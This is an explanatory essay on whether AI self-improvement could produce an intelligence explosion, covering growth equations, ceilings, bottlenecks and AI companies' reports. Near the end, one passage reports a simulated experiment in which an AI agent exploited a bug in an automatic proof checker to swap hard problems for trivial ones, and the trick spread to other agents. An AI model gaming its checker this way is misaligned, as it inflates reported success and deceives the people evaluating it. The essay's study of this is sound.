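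If so, the pace may not last. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that AI is using up the supply of good open problems like a non-renewable resource. New problems will appear, some suggested by the new proofs, but when AI next improves, there will not be decades' worth of unsolved problems just above the human level. OpenAI's model also made no reported progress on more than 90 percent of the problems it was given. Some of those may need only more computing time, while others may be far harder.

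Solving a problem also does not necessarily have much practical effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. The work on the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, makes some fast methods for checking whether a number is prime certain to be right, but existing methods were already fast and almost never wrong. Aaronson expects people to find practical uses for some of the ideas once they understand them. If so, the speed at which people can absorb the proofs may now limit the value of those ideas, unless AI systems take over that work as well.

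### Why medicine may be slower

Mathematics avoids most of the obstacles on Amodei's list. A comparison with developing a drug shows how unusual that is:

| Limiting factor | Proving a theorem | Developing a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the world | Hours or days of computing | Months for animal experiments, years for human trials |
| Need for data | Almost none beyond published mathematics | Many measurements, often noisy or incomplete |
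| Complexity | Some proofs may be impossibly long | One change can affect the whole body |
| Human constraints | Very few | Consent, safety rules and regulation |

A computer can often check whether a proof is right, and a wrong one wastes only computing time, while a wrong guess about a drug can take years to discover and may harm people.

Amodei is nevertheless optimistic about biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. A few scientists make several of these discoveries each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries also seem to have been possible years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since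 the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

The evidence is suggestive but has some gaps. Successful scientists also get better laboratories and more money, which help them succeed again. Part of the delay with CRISPR came from waiting for data. Researchers worked out in 2005 that CRISPR stores fragments of virus DNA, but they needed databases of virus genes to see this, and those databases were much smaller in the 1980s. Greater intelligence might have shortened the 25 years considerably, but probably not to one year.

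Greater intelligence could bring more drugs to patients even if it did not make trials any faster. If a drug takes three years to devise and seven to test, a mind that could devise it instantly would still need seven years. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If better judgement raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. How much of that gain is possible depends on how many failures a sufficiently intelligent observer could have predicted from the data available beforehand, which nobody knows yet.

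## How a ceiling limits self-improvement

Extra intelligence might help a great deal or hardly at all with designing a better mind, as with any other task. This task is unusual because success makes the next attempt easier. I. J. Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on this loop, and how far the loop can go depends on whether it meets a ceiling.

### The premise that denies a ceiling

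In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
3. A better designer can always design a better machine.
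4. The machine can therefore design a successor more intelligent than itself, which can do the same in turn, and so on.

The third step depends on intelligence having no ceiling. If people happened to build the most intelligent machine possible, it would be a better designer than any human, but it couldn't design anything more intelligent than itself. The loop would also stop if more intelligent machines were possible but too hard for the current one to find.

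Chalmers makes this step an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker could then build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. If a hundredfold increase is enough for superintelligence, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations of 10 percent each, so a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would not change the conclusion.

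Even shrinking gains might be enough, depending on how fast they shrink. Suppose the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is a fixed share of the one before:

| Each gain as a share of the last | Total improvement over endless generations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times |
| 98% | about 130 times |
| 99% | about 17,000 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Every row except the last has a ceiling, but the ceilings in the third and fourth rows differ by a factor of more than 100. Nobody can measure machine intelligence well enough to tell those two rows apart after a few generations.

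Chalmers also describes three kinds of obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Structural obstacles would break the self-improvement loop. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink too fast. A correlation obstacle would let the loop run but make it less important, for example if machines became ever better at programming without getting better at science. Manifestation obstacles stop a capable mind from using its abilities, and include wars, shortages, laws and lack of motivation. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation is the obstacle most likely to prevent an explosion.

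Chalmers's main evidence against diminishing returns is Alan Turing, who was perhaps only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

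Yudkowsky offers more evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats self-improvement as an investment. A mind puts thought into improving minds, and the return is the extra thinking power it gains. Natural selection didn't become any cleverer over the past few million years, yet the brains of human ancestors kept growing, and their abilities seem to have grown even faster. Yudkowsky argues that if constant effort brought such gains, a designer that became cleverer as it worked should do even better. Unlike the example of Turing, this evidence covers a long series of improvements, but the series ends at the human brain, so it can't show whether there is a ceiling just above human level.

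Hutter takes the possibility of a maximum more seriously, because the formal measure on which AIXI scores highest has one. Minds that reached the maximum could differ only in speed and in what information they had. Hutter points out that if people are not far below it, they could record a society of such minds and follow events in slow motion. He also notes that small gains near the maximum might still matter, because a tiny lead could decide who wins a competition, as a split second does in a race.

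### Growth that speeds up or slows down

Economists often describe such loops with an equation that Ord writes as

dA/dt = k × A<sup>r</sup>

Here A is a mind's level of ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much present ability speeds up further growth. If r is 1, a mind that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If r is 0.5, it improves 1.41 times as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

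The consequences are easiest to see from the time each doubling takes, which is 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the doubling before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
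| 2 | half | just under 2 years |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop, so diminishing returns of this kind slow growth without creating a ceiling. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is two years if r is 2 and about 3.4 years if r is 1.5. Mathematicians call the point where the curve becomes vertical a singularity.

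The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives an example with r equal to 2. Bostrom calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving it by the difficulty of improving it. If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it, a system twice as intelligent improves four times as fast.

An equation can predict runaway growth that never happens. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this type of curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Thorstad recounts that population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but that in 2019 the United Nations projected it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. On the predicted date, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Ord thinks such a model can still be useful if it fits a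 large part of the growth, even though it must stop holding before the curve becomes vertical.

### Whether good ideas run out

Thorstad expects growth in machine intelligence to slow because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder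 to find no matter who is looking.

Ord explains how economists put this into the equation. One number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Another, λ, measures how much additional researchers help, which is usually less than proportionately because they duplicate one another's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, so growth slows. But suppose the researchers are AI programs and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. Each rise in A then lets the same computers run more researchers, so

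r = 1 + λ − β

and growth speeds up whenever λ is larger than β. Ideas can get harder to find while the supply of researchers grows even faster.

Moore's law implies about 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the work that automated researchers could do, their capacity would have grown much faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's evidence about chips is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, provided that better chips lead to more research.

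Thorstad's case is stronger on that condition. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Similarly, making more copies of the same researcher adds labour without raising intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says that its difference from a real intelligence explosion remains important.

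Genewein and colleagues are less worried about research getting harder. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, whereas a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by diverting computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, as hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending rises 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. At that pace, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months. More AI researchers would speed up only the thinking part of research, since experiments still take time.

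Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also reply to recent sceptics in *Rebooting the Singularity*, on philosophical and empirical grounds, and argue that people should take the hypothesis more seriously. Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis implausible in the 2022 working paper, but undersupported in the published version. The milder word seems right, because nobody has measured r for AI research well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.

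### How long each round takes

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer by adding researchers. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can't run more than ten times as fast. A thousandfold speedup of the nine tenths makes the whole process 9.9 times as fast, and a millionfold speedup adds almost nothing more.

This problem doesn't appear in the growth equation, which treats every improvement as instantly available for making the next. Real systems improve in rounds, since a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many take a finite time, and only if the gains add up without limit.

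Suppose a mind starts at level 1, and each round takes a year and adds the square of the current level. The levels are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is very fast, but the level is always finite. The equation with r equal to 2 and the same starting pace reaches infinity after one year.

If each round adds only 1 but takes half as long as the round before, and the first round takes a year, the mind passes every finite level within two years. The same would happen with the shrinking gains in Yampolskiy's harmonic series, because their sum has no limit. Walsh's gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on can never take the total past 2, however short the rounds become.

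Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, and improving how models are trained takes months. A model can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but these rewrites will probably soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same. On this view, growth will most likely speed up while AI shortens generation times, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter.

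Unlike a ceiling, which limits how far minds can improve, a bottleneck of this kind limits how fast they improve. Even with the bottleneck, progress might be too fast for people to keep up with. Ord observes that even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

The simplest way to add a ceiling is to multiply exponential growth by a factor that shrinks as the limit gets closer:

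dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. When A is tiny compared with K, the last factor is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, ability rises half as fast as it would without a ceiling, and at the ceiling it stops rising. Ability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, a pattern called logistic growth.

These three minds start at level 1 with the same initial growth rate. One unit of time is the doubling time of the unlimited curve.

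| Doubling times | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1 million | Ceiling at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

After five doubling times, the mind with the lowest ceiling is only 3 percent behind the mind with none. No test of intelligence is that precise, so an observer could not tell which of the three curves they were watching. Rapid progress is therefore very weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

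Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to a million postpones the flattening by only about ten doubling times, which would be ten years if ability doubled annually.

Runaway growth is just as hard to identify from a short record. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Ord points out that the growth rate could keep rising this way forever without the measure becoming infinite. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period can't show whether it has one without strong assumptions about its shape. The choice of scale matters less here than it did for chess, since a measure that becomes infinite on a certain date does so on a logarithmic scale too.

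### Where growth might level off

Ord lists the ceilings from highest to lowest: the limits of intelligence itself, resources, chips, neural networks, training data, and faults in the first system. Intelligence itself has limits because even an ideal reasoner could lose a game stacked against it. Resources are limited partly because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially knowledge that people can't put into words.

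An intelligence explosion could hit a ceiling before it produces an all-knowing or perfectly rational system, though people who write about such explosions sometimes assume it would not. In that case, two explosions that begin with different systems could end at very different levels.

Genewein and colleagues take a more immediate view, listing seven things that could slow or stop progress beyond human-level AI:

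| Possible obstacle | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations, practice and data that models generate |
| Money, energy or materials run short | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks prove insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| Models can't form new concepts | Learning from raw data, or large groups of AIs |
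| Nobody can grade superhuman work | AI that writes tests and helps people check answers |
| Society deliberately slows progress | Economic, political and military competition |

They don't claim to know which of these would only cause delays. The fifth would come closest to a ceiling on what a single system can learn. It rests on a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not discover fundamentally new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton, and think it highly improbable that this model would work out general relativity. Nobody has run that experiment. The recent mathematical results don't refute the hypothesis, because a proof can be new and very hard to find but still use only existing concepts.

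Grading is a more practical problem. A self-improving system has to decide which changes to keep, and if its test is faulty, it will keep changes that only exploit the fault. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. The checker recorded more solved problems, but the group had not become any better at mathematics.

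### What AI companies report

Most of the evidence about whether the self-improvement loop has begun comes from companies describing their own work. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

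About six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs by itself.

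These statements may be consistent. The News International reports that the share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but that around 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Writing code is also only part of developing a model. If it took 30 percent of each round, making it instant would speed up the round by a factor of only 1.4. A steady index doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing, since progress might have slowed without it.

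Google also released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks, but this doesn't measure generation time, because several models can come from one round of development. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes.

Companies may also have a financial reason to describe self-improvement as close. According to 鲍, in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's spending at a conference in Berkeley in August 2026. Sekhon admitted that models were still far from redesigning their whole architecture, and compared their current help with using steam engines to build the next steam engines. Two other speakers, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, expected full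 self-improvement in 2027 or 2028. The October report seems the more persuasive of Google DeepMind's two statements, because a company spending around $200 billion in a year on AI has little to gain from reporting no speed-up.

### When each generation has a new architecture

A Hopfield network of 1,000 units can't store more than 2,000 random patterns, and people seem unable to relate five variables at once. Genewein and colleagues give a general reason to expect such limits. Building assumptions about the world into a system helps it learn from less data, but usually lowers the best performance it could reach, no matter how much computing power it has.

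A proof that one mind's learning has a ceiling doesn't refute Good's argument, because each machine designs its successor, which need not share its architecture. The sequence of improvements would stop only if some machine in it could not design a successor with a higher ceiling.

A line of limited minds could even grow almost as fast as one unlimited mind. Suppose that each new architecture has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and takes over when the old one is halfway to its limit. On the logistic curve, each tenfold gain then takes about 4.2 doubling times, compared with 3.3 if there were no ceilings at all. If each successor takes over only when the old mind has reached 90 percent of its limit, a tenfold gain takes about 6.5. (These figures leave out the time it takes to find the new architecture, which could easily be the longest part.)

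The sequence could still fail if a mind is too limited to design a mind better than itself, as dogs presumably are. Humans have already built machines that beat them at Go and prove theorems they couldn't, so humans can produce successors that surpass them in at least some abilities. A mind could also reach a design that every small change makes worse, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks an intelligent designer could often jump to one of those better designs, which natural selection can't do.

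A designer doesn't have to understand its successor. Evolution involves no understanding, yet it produced human brains, and a mind with a blind spot of the kind McGinn describes might build a mind without that blind spot by trying many designs and testing them. But it would need a test for an ability it lacks. A Go program is easy to test because it only has to win, but a mind that can't tell a correct explanation of consciousness from nonsense might have no way to test one.

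Self-improvement also needs information from outside. Under Legg's theorem, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. If a program redesigns itself by a fixed rule with no outside input, a full description of its millionth version needs only the first version, the rule and the number one million, which adds about 20 bits. Later versions are therefore barely more complex than the first version and the rule together, so they can't learn every sequence up to a much higher level of complexity, even if each has a new architecture. Data and experiments remove this limit, and it may seldom matter in practice because simple predictors can learn a great deal.

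Physical limits apply to the whole sequence of successors, so succession can't support the strict form of the claim that intelligence is unbounded. It gives much more support to the practical form, because the ceiling of any one architecture no longer determines how far the sequence can go.

But a person who hopes to be enhanced may not be satisfied with a successor. Chalmers expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, and Hutter expects the biological part of an augmented brain to become unnecessary. A person who keeps their brain's architecture also keeps its ceiling. They may escape the ceiling by replacing the architecture, but Schwitzgebel doubts whether the resulting mind would still be theirs.
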